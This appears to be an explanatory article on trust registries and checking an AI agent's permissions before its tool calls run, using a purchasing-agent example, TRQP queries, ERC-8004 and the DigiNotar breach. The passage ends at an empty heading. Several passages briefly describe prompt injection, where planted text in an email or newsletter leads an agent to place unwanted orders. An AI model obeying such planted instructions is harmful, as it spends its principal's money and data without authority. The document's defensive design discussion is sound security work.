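# Trust registries and checking an AI agent's permissions before it acts

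## AI agents, tool calls and the terms of authorisation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It can query databases, send emails, edit files or pay invoices, often over many steps, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. A chatbot that only replies to its user is not an agent in this sense. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals.

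When a program can spend money or change records, someone has to decide what it may do. Computer security calls this authorisation, and most of its decades of practice developed around programs whose steps a programmer had fixed in advance. With an agent, the user states a goal and the model works out the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that two routes to the same goal can involve different data and services, and that permission for one route need not cover the other. Checking the goal therefore does not establish that a particular action is permitted. One way to check the action is through a trust registry, a service that others can query to learn who may do what on an organisation's behalf.

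### A purchasing agent

Suppose Firm A, a manufacturer, runs a purchasing agent that orders machine parts from Supplier B. An employee at Firm A authorised the agent, set a limit of $5,000 an order and gave it a login to Supplier B's ordering system. If she leaves the firm, her colleagues may not remember that the agent is still running.

The figures are ordinary ones. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, prints a sample permit for an agent that may charge up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a day. (Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system in question, which matters more for its test results than for the sample.)

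The case is awkward because neither firm has all the relevant information. Firm A knows the limit and whether the employee still works there. Supplier B has the parts and can refuse, but it sees only what arrives over the network. To Supplier B the agent is external, and Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of their project.

### From the model's output to the warehouse

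A language model outputs text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The model can output a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters. Other software then has to act on the request.

Suppose Firm A is running low on a certain bearing. Its software sends the model the task and a list of available tools. One of these is a function called place_order, listed with a description and its parameters (part number, quantity and price). The model returns a tool call that names place_order and fills in the parameters for 400 bearings at $11.50 each, or $4,600 in all. At this point the tool call is only a few lines of data describing an order, and no message has left Firm A.

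Next, Firm A's own code reads those lines and runs the function, which sends the order to Supplier B over the network along with the agent's login. Supplier B's system records the order and returns an order number, and the warehouse packs the bearings. Firm A's code passes the order number to the model as text, and the model outputs either another tool call or a closing message to the user. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for its own models, with the application running the code as a separate step. One of its example tools issues refunds for lost orders, so running the code can move money.

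Firm A can still stop the order after the model outputs the tool call and before the firm's code runs the function. Supplier B can stop it after the message arrives and before its system records the order. After that, the two firms can only cancel, return or dispute an existing order.

Engineers call the code on Firm A's side the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word for everything that runs between one model call and the next. Developers already build pauses into the harness. Uchibeke's system adds a function that runs before every tool call and holds the call until a decision comes back. A cruder arrangement has a person make the decision. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* describes an approval setting for certain external tools that can pause a run until someone approves the call.

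Some tools leave no such gap. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the customer's software sees the call. Firm A, however, defines and runs its ordering function itself, as customers do in the vast majority of tool use, according to Anthropic.

Listing a tool and checking the format of a call do not establish that the agent has permission to act. Firm A put place_order on the model's list of tools, but, as Zhou and Zhang note, availability determines only what the agent can invoke. The agent can therefore place any order, including ones Firm A would never want. Checking the format does little to prevent such orders. OpenAI's strict mode reliably makes the parameters fit the form the developer declared, so the quantity will be a number, but an unwanted order for 40,000 would still pass.

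The model's own judgement does not count as permission either. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the model's choice to call a tool as a proposal that a control outside the model must accept or refuse. They assume that models are unreliable on questions of authority, but not necessarily malicious. One reason for this unreliability is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

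### Who is calling, and what Firm A allows

Supplier B's system starts with authentication, which means establishing who is making a request. The simplest method is a secret key, where the system treats whoever sends the key as Firm A's purchasing agent. Surapani and colleagues identify this as the weakness of such keys, because the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one.

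A credential can carry more information. It is a signed statement that the agent carries and presents, for example a statement that this agent may order parts for Firm A up to $5,000 an order. The digital signature lets Supplier B verify that Firm A issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since. (Many security writers call passwords and keys credentials too, but a bare key states nothing about what its holder may do.)

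Authorisation is a further decision about whether that party may do what it requests, which a valid login does not settle. On Monday the agent orders 400 bearings for $4,600, and Firm A allows it. On Tuesday it orders 500 for $5,750, which is over the limit. On Thursday the employee leaves, and Firm A withdraws the permission she gave. On Friday an order identical to Monday's comes in, and Firm A no longer allows it. If nobody has disabled the login, Supplier B's login check returns the same result for all three orders.

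Fernández-Fernández (2026) argues in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that authentication or delegation may be necessary for authorisation, but neither is sufficient to establish that a specific request is authorised. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent can pass authentication and step outside its mandate a moment later, because planted text has rewritten its goals or the model has called a tool in error. Authentication as currently standardised does not let the other party determine whether the agent's next action falls within its mandate.

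Authorisation checks can miss unwanted actions that fall within an agent's permissions. Suppose that planted text in a trade newsletter leads the agent to order 400 bearings that nobody needs. The order goes to the right supplier and comes to less than the $5,000 limit, so it passes the check. Uchibeke concedes that his own type of system offers no defence against actions that stay within the permitted scope but have unintended effects.

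Permission can also lapse for one order while it remains in force for the rest. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000 each. Someone then withdraws an approval that one order depended on. The standing permission has not changed, but the system must reject that order at execution if the operator's rules tie it to the approval.

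Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. The employee's $5,000 arrangement is a grant. If Firm A also wanted a manager to confirm every order above $4,000, each confirmation would be an approval, and the manager could withdraw it while the order was in a queue.

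### Passing authority on and taking it back

The employee could authorise the agent only because Firm A had first authorised her. Delegation means passing some of one's own authority to another party, so she cannot give the agent a larger budget than she has. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, it should pass on only the authority that part requires. An agent that compares prices, for example, needs permission to read catalogues but not to place orders. Surapani and colleagues call this narrowing of authority "attenuation".

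Authority for one action does not extend to other actions either. Zhou and Zhang observe that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Firm A's agent may read the stock records to see which parts are short, but it has no right to forward them to Supplier B, which could probably use them in the next price negotiation.

People often delegate without spelling any of this out. Surapani and colleagues give the example "triage these tickets", which expresses a goal and leaves the model to infer the operations. Firm A's version might be "keep us in bearings". Before a machine can check an order against that instruction, someone has to state explicitly which operations the agent may perform, on which objects, with which recipients and for how long, and how far it may delegate in turn. The $5,000 limit is easy to write down, but specifying which bearings Firm A needs is much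 harder.

Revocation means withdrawing an authorisation before it expires. When a person leaves, a firm closes her accounts, but the agent's login to Supplier B is a separate account and may keep working until someone remembers to close it. Surapani and colleagues consider revoking an agent's authorisation harder than offboarding a person. Revocation can become necessary when a task ends, a key leaks, the firm changes the model or its instructions, or the agent starts calling tools in an abnormal pattern. They also recommend a "retired" state for agents, separate from deletion, to preserve the record of who authorised what.

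The employee authorised the agent on Firm A's behalf. When she leaves, the firm might want the arrangement to end or to continue under her successor. Software can't settle this, so Firm A has to decide, and Supplier B has to be able to find out what it decided.

### Asking first or examining the records

Security engineers split the job of refusing a request between two components. NIST's *Glossary* defines a policy decision point as the component that computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces those decisions when a request comes in. For Firm A's order, the decision point determines whether it is permitted, and the enforcement point allows or blocks it.

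The two components can be in different places, even different companies. Supplier B's ordering system is well placed to block an order, but Firm A holds the spending limit and the staff list. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. A control close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce anything, while one close to the resource has more power to enforce but often has information only about who holds the login.

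One way to address the problem of Friday's order is a pre-execution check, an authorisation decision that must be made before the action runs. When Supplier B receives the order, it asks whether this agent may place this order for this amount at this moment, and holds the order until it has a reply. If the reply is no, the order does not go to the warehouse. Firm A can also run such a check, after the agent makes the tool call and before the function runs.

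The other answer is an audit after the order has gone through. Both firms keep records, and someone examines them to find breaches and establish who is answerable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company then has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

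An auditor investigating Friday's order would want the tool call with its parameters, the message to Supplier B, the employee's authorisation, and the date on which Firm A withdrew it. Without that date, the auditor cannot tell whether the order was compliant or a breach. Nian and colleagues treat this as a third possible result, undecidable from the record, and use "auditability" to mean that a system preserves enough trustworthy evidence to avoid it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identifies the harness as the place where software produces or loses audit evidence.

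A system can both check permission before an action and record the decision. Uchibeke's system writes a signed record of every decision, whether the order is accepted or refused. But to check first, Supplier B needs a source that it can query while the order is pending and whose answers Firm A vouches for.

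## What a trust registry is and who stands behind it

The Trust Over IP Foundation (ToIP), an industry body that writes specifications for digital credentials, defines a trust registry as "a repository that serves as a source for authority statements or other governed information" about a community. The definition comes from version 2.0 of its Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP), a read-only standard for querying registries.

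ToIP's Trust Registry Task Force dates from June 2021 and grew out of work on digital health passes, not AI agents. Its sample question is whether a given hospital may issue a given vaccination credential. Supplier B similarly needs to know whether Firm A's agent may order bearings.

### The parts of the definition

The authority is the party that makes the statements. ToIP lets almost anyone fill this role, including states, companies, churches, online communities and open source projects. An authority need not be a legal entity, but the people who rely on it must recognize it. Firm A is the obvious authority on what its agent may buy, since the agent spends Firm A's money.

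ToIP calls an authority's collected policies its governance framework. Firm A's would include its purchasing rules: which employees may set up an agent, how much the agent may spend, and what happens to the agent when the employee leaves. Most of the framework is written for people to read. An authority statement puts one piece of it into machine-readable form by naming an authority, an entity, an action and a resource. For example, Firm A might state that its purchasing agent may place orders for machine parts.

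The registry takes its statements from a system of record, which here could be Firm A's staff and purchasing databases. TRQP covers only reading from a registry, and ToIP leaves the design and updating of the system of record out of scope. A registry can therefore follow the protocol fully and still return a wrong answer if nobody at Firm A recorded that the employee had left.

The service also needs a registry operator to run it. The operator can be the authority itself or a specialist working for it. If Firm A hires a specialist, every answer Supplier B gets depends on Firm A keeping its decisions up to date and the specialist passing them on unaltered.

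### Older registers of who may do what

Professional licensing works in much the same way. A medical board decides who may practise and keeps a register of them. A hospital about to hire a surgeon checks the register because her certificate would not show a recent suspension. In ToIP's own example, an association of motor vehicle administrators, acting for its member states, authorises a state's motor vehicle department to issue driving licences.

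Before a bank lends to a limited liability company, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), it checks the state registry to see that the company exists and is in good standing, and finds out who manages it. It then contacts those people to confirm their authority, because the registry entry does not establish it. The paper proposes a registry for a new kind of legal entity through which AI agents would do business. A counterparty would check the agent's signature against a public key in the registry, which takes milliseconds. The state or a body it designates would stand behind the entries.

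The European Union already has registers of this sort that software can read. Under its 2014 eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and signatures, each member state publishes a trusted list of the "qualified" providers it supervises. These companies have passed an assessment and may, for example, issue certificates for legally binding signatures. A new provider may not start offering a qualified service until the list shows it as qualified.

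Web browsers rely on something similar. A certificate authority is an organisation that signs certificates confirming that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. The browser accepts a certificate if its signature can be traced back to an organisation on a list that the browser's maker has approved. The certificate is a credential, and the approved list is close to a trust registry in which the browser maker is the authority and each entry identifies an organisation that may vouch for websites.

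### Directories, credentials and other neighbours

Vendors use the word "registry" for several systems that do other jobs. The table compares them using Friday's order, which arrives the day after Firm A withdraws the agent's permission.

| System | What it holds or does | What Supplier B could learn about Friday's order |
|---|---|---|
| Trust registry | An authority's statements about who may do what | Whether Firm A still permits the agent to order |
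| Agent directory | Names, addresses and advertised skills of agents | That the agent exists and how to reach it |
| Credential | A signed statement that the agent carries | What Firm A permitted on the day it signed |
| Revocation list | Identifiers of credentials that an issuer has withdrawn | Whether Firm A has withdrawn this credential |
| Policy engine | Rules, and software that applies them to a request | Whether the order meets the rules, if the facts supplied are right |
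| Reputation register | Ratings of past conduct | How earlier trading partners rated the agent |

Directories are the easiest to mistake for trust registries, because they often check something. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems, including the MCP Registry, a central catalogue of servers that offer tools to AI applications. Publishers must log in with an account at GitHub, the code-hosting site, and must prove they control a company's domain name before using it in an entry. These checks establish who published the entry, but not what an agent may do at another firm.

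Other directories collect agent cards, which are descriptions developers publish of their own agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) classes these as self-claims and points out that recording them on a blockchain makes them lasting and visible but doesn't make them accurate.

Credentials overlap with registries more than directories do. ToIP allows an authority to issue the same statement as a credential, publish it in a registry, or do both. According to the task force's web page, credentials alone are not enough because at some point one has to look outside the credential to find out who made its issuer the authority. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) reports an experimental set-up that has this limit. Its agents present signed credentials to each other across organisations, using keys anchored in a shared ledger. The scheme assumes that both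 sides already trust the ledger and the organisations that issued the credentials.

A revocation list has a different gap. It records only withdrawn credentials, so a credential that Firm A never issued will not be on it. If Supplier B treats any credential not on the list as valid, it will accept a good enough forgery.

### Which systems qualify

ToIP's phrase "other governed information" is broad enough to include a club's list of its members' addresses. A narrower reading is more useful for checking an agent before it acts. Under that reading, a trust registry needs a named authority with standing in the matter, entries that state what someone may do, and a way for the relying party (the party that acts on the answer, here Supplier B) to query them.

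#### The three ERC-8004 registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single company controls. The standard is meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess one another even if they have not dealt with each other before. It is still a draft, but two of its three registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026.

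The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, an owner and a link to a file describing the agent. Anyone can register an agent, and nobody approves the entry. A later revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* says that the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the entries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed at least one service address. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions accounted for 48.3% of the agents.

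The Identity Registry does establish who may act for an agent within the ERC-8004 system itself, but Supplier B cannot learn from it what Firm A allows. Entries can also be sold. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, notes that when an agent's number changes hands, its ratings go with it. If Supplier B had attached a permission to the number, the buyer would get that too.

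The Reputation Registry holds ratings, which almost any account can submit. The main restriction is that an agent's owner and operators cannot rate it, but they can easily get round this by opening more accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum as showing this kind of coordinated behaviour, and 59.2% and 90.6% on the other two blockchains. Submitting a rating cost a median of about five and a half cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

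*AgentValve* (2026) concludes that a purchasing agent that turns such a score directly into a payment decision can put an unlimited sum at risk. Honest ratings would not help with Friday's order either, because however many there were, they would not show Supplier B that Firm A withdrew its permission on Thursday.

The Validation Registry records independent checkers' scores, from 0 to 100, for particular pieces of work. According to Singh, its developers withdrew it for rework and it is not part of the official deployment. Its entries would cover work an agent has produced, so they too would not show what the agent may do next.

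So none of the three is a trust registry, although a blockchain registry can be one. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) gives the code for one in which only authorised issuers can register, suspend or revoke an agent. Its verification function returns "true" if the agent's entry is active and unexpired and the issuer is still authorised. The function takes only the agent's identifier, so it shows whether an agent may take part, but not which actions it may take, such as reading a catalogue or placing an order.

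#### SecureAuth's Agent Trust Registry

SecureAuth (2026), a security company, opened what it calls an Agent Trust Registry to the public in April 2026. The registry covers AI agents widely used at large companies. For each one, it provides a trust score, data on the agent's identity and governance, and advice on deploying it safely. It is meant for security teams deciding whether to adopt an agent.

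Despite its name, SecureAuth's registry does not qualify as a trust registry, because it gives agents scores rather than permissions and SecureAuth has no standing to decide what Firm A's agent may buy. NHIMG, a group that publishes on the security of software identities, recommends using the registry's data to help decide whether to approve an agent before it goes into service, but not as a substitute for enforcing policy. Firm A could adopt a rule that no agent with a low score may connect to its ordering system. Firm A would then be the authority, and SecureAuth's score would be one of the facts it considers.

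#### A company's list of its own agents

Companies can now buy this kind of list. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* advertises private and public registries of a company's agents. Microsoft sells an enterprise directory of agents called Entra Agent ID, which Singh and colleagues include in their comparison.

A spreadsheet that lists only agents and their owners is an inventory. If Firm A's list also states what each agent may do, it is a trust registry. It can be public or private, since ToIP lets the operator decide who may query it. But if only Firm A's own software can reach the list, it is a trust registry for Firm A alone. Firm A can use it to stop the order internally, but Supplier B cannot use it to check the agent's permissions.

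#### A card network's register of keys

Visa (2025) announced the Trusted Agent Protocol to help online shops tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. Mastercard has a counterpart, Agent Pay. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* how the two work at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites. Agents have to register, and each card network hosts a directory of its registered agents' public keys. When an agent signs a request to a shop, Cloudflare looks up the key and verifies the signature. It also checks that the request is recent and not a copy of an earlier one.

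A card network vouches for the agents it admits to these directories, whereas a directory of keys that anyone could join would be useful only for authentication. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* refers to "Visa-approved" agents, which suggests that a key's presence in Visa's directory means Visa has approved the agent to deal with shops. If so, the directory counts as a trust registry, but only for that approval.

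The seven checks that Lohe and Allen list don't cover the cardholder's permission, because none of them compares the purchase with what the cardholder asked for. One check looks at a label that indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, but the agent supplies the label itself.

### Who decides on listing and removal

When Firm A lists its own agents, it is deciding about its own money, so outsiders have little cause to complain, but the authority behind a shared registry decides about other people's agents. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a shop block most automated traffic while admitting every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard. If many shops switched it on, a developer rejected by both networks would lose access to all of them, even though no shop had made a decision about that developer.

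*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hierarchy modelled on the internet's domain name system. Several of the researchers work at the China Internet Network Information Center. At the top of the hierarchy, a body called the Agent Root decides which registries to trust. The registries enrol agents, and search services return only agents from trusted registries. For instance, an agent belonging to abc.com could register under the suffix atiagent.cn and become abc.com.atiagent.cn.

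If a registry becomes compromised or malicious, the root directs the search services to stop trusting it. This contains a bad registry quickly, but it would also remove every honest agent under the same suffix from search results. Someone at the root also has to decide what counts as malicious.

Each time Supplier B asks about Firm A's agent, the operator can also infer that the two firms are about to trade. ToIP warns that identifiers in queries, combined with network addresses, could let someone trace requests back to the parties. It suggests disguising queries or randomising response times.

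TRQP guards against arbitrary decisions mainly by making an authority's rules public. The authority's identifier must lead to its governance framework, so a developer whose agent is refused can at least read the rules. TRQP has no appeal procedure. Medical boards hold hearings, and a doctor who loses her licence can usually go to court, but an agent registry would have to write equivalent protections into its own framework.

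Registries without a gatekeeper have not worked well so far. Any agent can register under ERC-8004, and within four months its registries filled up with placeholders and coordinated ratings. I would not expect Supplier B to ship goods just because an agent is on an open list.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Suppose the registry returns "authorised" for Friday's order and Supplier B ships $4,600 of bearings. If Firm A never recorded the withdrawal, it has a weak case for refusing to pay, because courts in many countries hold a firm to an order when the firm itself led the seller to believe the buyer had authority. If Firm A did record the withdrawal but the operator failed to pass it on, both firms will probably hold the operator responsible. Wrongly refusing a valid order can also be costly, because Firm A may have to stop a production line for lack of parts.

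TRQP has no rule on liability for wrong answers. ToIP offers the specification "as is", and whoever implements or uses it bears the risk. The EU's rules for trust services are the nearest developed model. Article 13 of eIDAS makes a provider liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by failing to meet its obligations under the regulation. Better Regulation's *Article 13 Liability and burden of proof* reproduces the version in force since May 2024, which adds an express right to seek compensation.

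Under the original text, in *Chapter III Trust Services*, the injured party must prove intention or negligence if the provider is not qualified. If the provider is qualified, the law presumes intention or negligence unless the provider proves otherwise. That presumption would matter a good deal to Supplier B, which could hardly show what went wrong inside an operator's data centre. Providers can limit their liability by announcing limits on the use of their service in advance, provided that third parties can recognise those limits.

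It is unclear how many agent registries these rules would cover. The 2024 amendment added signed attestations of a person's or object's attributes to the list of trust services, and an attribute can be a permission. A specialist that sells attestations of what agents may do might therefore fall under Article 13. Firm A probably would not, because it answers questions about its own agent for free and the regulation covers services normally offered for payment. In most cases, the contract between the parties would decide who pays for any damage.

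### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google's websites to people in Iran. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered that certificate, nearly all of them Iranian.

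The signature on the false certificate was genuine, and DigiNotar was on the browser makers' approved lists, so the certificate passed ordinary checks. Google's Chrome browser flagged it because Google had built in a separate list of the organisations that could certify its own sites, and DigiNotar was not on that list.

DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July. It revoked the false certificates it found, missed the Google one, and did not warn the public. Fox-IT later reported that all the certificate-signing servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one login with a weak password gave access to them all.

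Because of the intruder, DigiNotar had no complete record of the certificates its systems had signed, and it could not revoke those it did not know about. Its online status service worked like a revocation list, returning "good" for any serial number not recorded as revoked. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the service to return "revoked" for every serial number it did not recognise, so only certificates on its list of known certificates could pass.

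An intruder in an agent registry would need to do even less. Adding one entry would make every supplier that relies on the registry accept the intruder's agent, even if Firm A's and Supplier B's systems had no flaws. ToIP lists the compromise of a trust anchor, the source on which all the other checks depend, among the threats implementers should plan for. It recommends several tiers of anchors and a plan for replacing compromised keys quickly, but conforming to TRQP doesn't require either.

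Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days of the public disclosure. Its legitimate customers, including Dutch government departments, had to replace their certificates quickly. The government took over the company's operations in early September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, which left little for anyone with a claim against it. Under eIDAS, qualified providers must now hold sufficient funds or liability insurance.

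## How a registry answers whether an agent is authorised

Supplier B is holding Friday's order and wants to know whether Firm A still permits the agent to place it. TRQP gives that question a fixed form, so Supplier B can put it to any customer's registry without learning how each customer keeps its records. Version 2.0 has two kinds of query. An authorization query checks whether an authority has authorised someone to take a given action on a given resource. A recognition query checks whether one authority accepts another as the right body to make such decisions.

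### The query

An authorization query has four required fields. For Friday's order, which arrived on the morning of 2 October 2026, they could look like this:

```json
{
  "entity_id": "purchasing-agent-7",
  "authority_id": "did:web:firm-a.example",
  "action": "place-order",
  "resource": "machine-parts"
}
```

Supplier B's software sends these lines to the registry over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use.

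The `entity_id` identifies the party whose permission is in question, here the agent. It only has to be unique within Firm A's records, so another firm may also have a purchasing-agent-7. The registry doesn't check that the order came from this agent. Supplier B takes the identifier from its own login check. If an impostor passes that check, the registry's reply will still describe the genuine agent's permissions.

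The `authority_id` identifies the body whose permission counts, and it must be unique worldwide. The example uses a decentralized identifier (DID), which software can look up to get the holder's public keys and network addresses. ToIP recommends that this lookup also lead to the address of the authority's registry.

The `action` and `resource` describe the agent's intended task, and Firm A chooses the words for both. Another customer might write `purchase` and `spare-parts` for the same task, and Supplier B would then have to use those terms when querying that customer's registry. ToIP recommends that authorities publish their terms and make them discoverable through a registry query, but version 2.0 defines no query that returns them. In May 2025 the task force decided to develop a companion query language. ToIP's *TRQL*, an early proposal for that language, suggests standard verbs such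 as "issue" and "verify" for credentials, but none for placing an order.

A query can also have a fifth field, `context`, for further conditions. The standard defines a `time` for it and, in authorization queries, a `locator` for systems that need additional information. Groups of users can define more in a profile, their shared agreement on how to apply the standard.

### The reply

Firm A withdrew the agent's permission on Thursday, so an up-to-date registry would return this:

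```json
{
  "entity_id": "purchasing-agent-7",
  "authority_id": "did:web:firm-a.example",
  "action": "place-order",
  "resource": "machine-parts",
  "authorized": false,
  "time_evaluated": "2026-10-02T09:05:01Z"
}
```

On Monday the same query would have returned `true`. The reply repeats the query's four fields so that Supplier B can match it to the query. It adds the result and the time the registry ran the query, according to the registry's clock. All six fields are required. The registry may also return a copy of the context, the time the query was about and a free-text message. Each operator words its own messages, so Supplier B's software can't depend on them.

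Earlier versions of the protocol gave more detail. ToIP (2024) published a draft in which a registry returned one of four statuses (current, expired, terminated or revoked) and the dates on which the authorisation began and ended. Under that draft, Supplier B would have learned on Friday that Firm A had revoked the permission the day before. Under version 2.0, Supplier B gets the same `false` whether Firm A revoked the permission yesterday, let it lapse last year or never gave it.

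The difference affects what Supplier B should do next, though not whether to ship the bearings. An expired permission often means somebody forgot to renew it, and a phone call may fix the problem. If Firm A revoked the permission yesterday and orders are still coming in, someone may be using a login that Firm A believes it has shut off.

The answer is short partly because the systems behind it vary. Firm A's staff and purchasing databases were not built for TRQP, so Firm A needs a "bridge", software that translates each query into a form the databases accept and the result back again. ToIP advises bridge developers to aim for the "lowest common denominator" across systems. Almost any system can produce a yes or a no, but many could not produce a spending limit in a form outsiders would understand.

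### Recognition between authorities

If Supplier B copies the `authority_id` from the order itself, a fraudster can invent an authority with a name close to Firm A's and run a registry for it that returns `true` to every query. If Firm A is an established customer, Supplier B can instead use the identifier it has on file from the contract. If Firm A is a new customer, Supplier B needs someone it already trusts to confirm the identifier.

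Suppose Supplier B belongs to a trade association that vets buyers and runs a registry of its own. Supplier B can send the association's registry a recognition query:

```json
{
  "entity_id": "did:web:firm-a.example",
  "authority_id": "did:web:parts-association.example",
  "action": "place-order",
  "resource": "machine-parts"
}
```

The `entity_id` is now Firm A rather than its agent, and the reply has a `recognized` field instead of `authorized`. If `recognized` is `true`, the association accepts Firm A as the authority on who may place these orders for it. The association need not have examined any of Firm A's agents, and it has no control over Firm A. Recognition can be one-sided. ToIP describes it as a referral between peers and gives the example of France recognising Germany as the issuer of German passports.

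Ayra, an association that is building a network of trust registries, puts the recognition query first in its draft guide for developers. Applied to Friday's order, its procedure has five steps:

1. Look up the association's DID to find the address of its registry.
2. Ask that registry whether the association recognises Firm A.
3. Look up Firm A's DID, which leads to the DID of Firm A's registry.
4. Look up the registry's DID to find its address.
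5. Ask Firm A's registry whether the agent may place the order.

Supplier B needs a yes to both queries, so reversing them would not change the result. But Supplier B would then be sending details of the order to a server that nobody has vouched for, and it couldn't yet use the reply. Supplier B can also save the results of the first four steps for later orders, though they may go out of date.

The slides in Ayra's *TRQP* (2025) show a similar division of work for a digital business card. Ayra's registry would record that a company group may manage issuers of the card, and the group's registry would record which of its member companies may issue it. Each registry covers only decisions its own authority can make.

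Chains can be longer, as when Supplier B's association recognises a foreign association that recognises Firm A. Recognition can pass between peers with no common root, which ToIP contrasts with the internet's domain name system, where a lookup follows a single tree down from the top. Each query covers only one pair of authorities, so Supplier B has to know in advance which foreign association to ask about. TRQP version 2.0 can't return a list of the authorities that an association recognises, although Ayra has proposed an extension that would. Supplier B must also decide how many links it will accept, because TRQP sets no limit.

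### "No", "not found" and "server error"

Every HTTPS reply has a numeric status code. A reply of `false` has code 200, the code for a successful query, because the registry did what Supplier B asked. Other codes mean the registry gave no decision about the agent.

| Reply | What Supplier B learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 200, `true` | The registry confirms the permission | Whether its records are up to date |
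| 200, `false` | The registry does not confirm the permission | The reason |
| 404, not found | The registry does not recognise the agent, authority, action or resource | Whether Firm A would allow the order |
| 500, server error | The registry has failed | Everything about the agent |
| 401, unauthorized | The registry did not accept Supplier B's own login | Everything about the agent |
| 400, bad request | The query was malformed or incomplete | Everything about the agent |

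Code 401 is easy to misread because its official name is "Unauthorized". It concerns Supplier B's access to the registry, not the agent's permission to order. If Supplier B's software treated the code as a refusal by Firm A, then when Supplier B's login expired, the software would tell every customer that their agents lacked authority.

A 404 may result from a query error, such as a mistyped identifier or the word `purchase` where Firm A uses `place-order`. It may also mean that Firm A has no record of the agent. ToIP's sample error message identifies the missing item, which helps a developer correct the query.

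Whether Friday's query returns `false` or 404 depends partly on how Firm A keeps its records. If Firm A marks the agent's permission as withdrawn, the query returns `false`. If it deletes the agent, the query may return 404, so Supplier B can't assume that a 404 means a typing error. Kesselman's *Ayra Authority Verification Profile (w/ TRQP Compliant OpenAPI spec)*, an early draft of rules for Ayra's network, makes the two responses harder to tell apart by using 404 for an authority that is "not recognized or not found".

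Supplier B learns nothing about the agent from a server error, and the same query may succeed a minute later. In the meantime, the order may wait, go through or fail, depending on how Supplier B has set up its ordering system.

### A $9,000 order

Suppose that on Wednesday, while the permission is still in force, the agent orders 100 shaft couplings at $90 each. The total is $9,000 and Firm A's limit is $5,000. A careful developer at Supplier B has anticipated this and adds the amount to the query:

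```json
"context": { "order_amount_usd": "9000" }
```

Firm A's registry records that purchasing-agent-7 may order machine parts, but its software doesn't recognise `order_amount_usd`. Version 2.0 requires a registry to ignore any context member it doesn't recognise and process the rest of the query. The registry therefore returns `true`, which correctly indicates that the agent may order machine parts. Supplier B takes this to mean that the agent may place a $9,000 order, and ships the couplings.

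Nothing in the reply reveals the mistake. If the registry returns the optional copy of the context, the reply can include the figure 9000 next to `true`, even though the software never compared that figure with anything.

Both firms have followed the standard. The rule lets newer software add conditions without breaking older registries. Skipping an unfamiliar item is harmless in many protocols, but skipping a condition on a permission can make a registry approve a request it would otherwise refuse. TRQP lacks the safeguard used in digital certificates, where an issuer can mark an extension as critical and software that doesn't recognise it must reject the certificate.

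Firm A could avoid the problem by defining an action that includes the limit, such as `place-order-up-to-5000`, and authorising the agent for it. For the $9,000 order, Supplier B would ask about `place-order-up-to-10000` and get `false` or 404, because a registry can ignore an unfamiliar context member but not an unfamiliar action. Both firms would need to agree on the bands, and Supplier B would have to work out which band an order falls into. Bands would not work for a daily limit, such as the $25,000 in Uchibeke's sample permit, because Supplier B can't see what the agent has bought elsewhere that day.

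A trade association could instead write a profile that requires every member's registry to take the amount into account. Supplier B would then need to know which registries follow the profile, and the standard reply has no field for that. It could easily check by sending each registry a test query for an order of $900 million. If Firm A's registry replies `true`, it is probably ignoring the amount, since Firm A is unlikely to have authorised an order that large.

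### Richer replies

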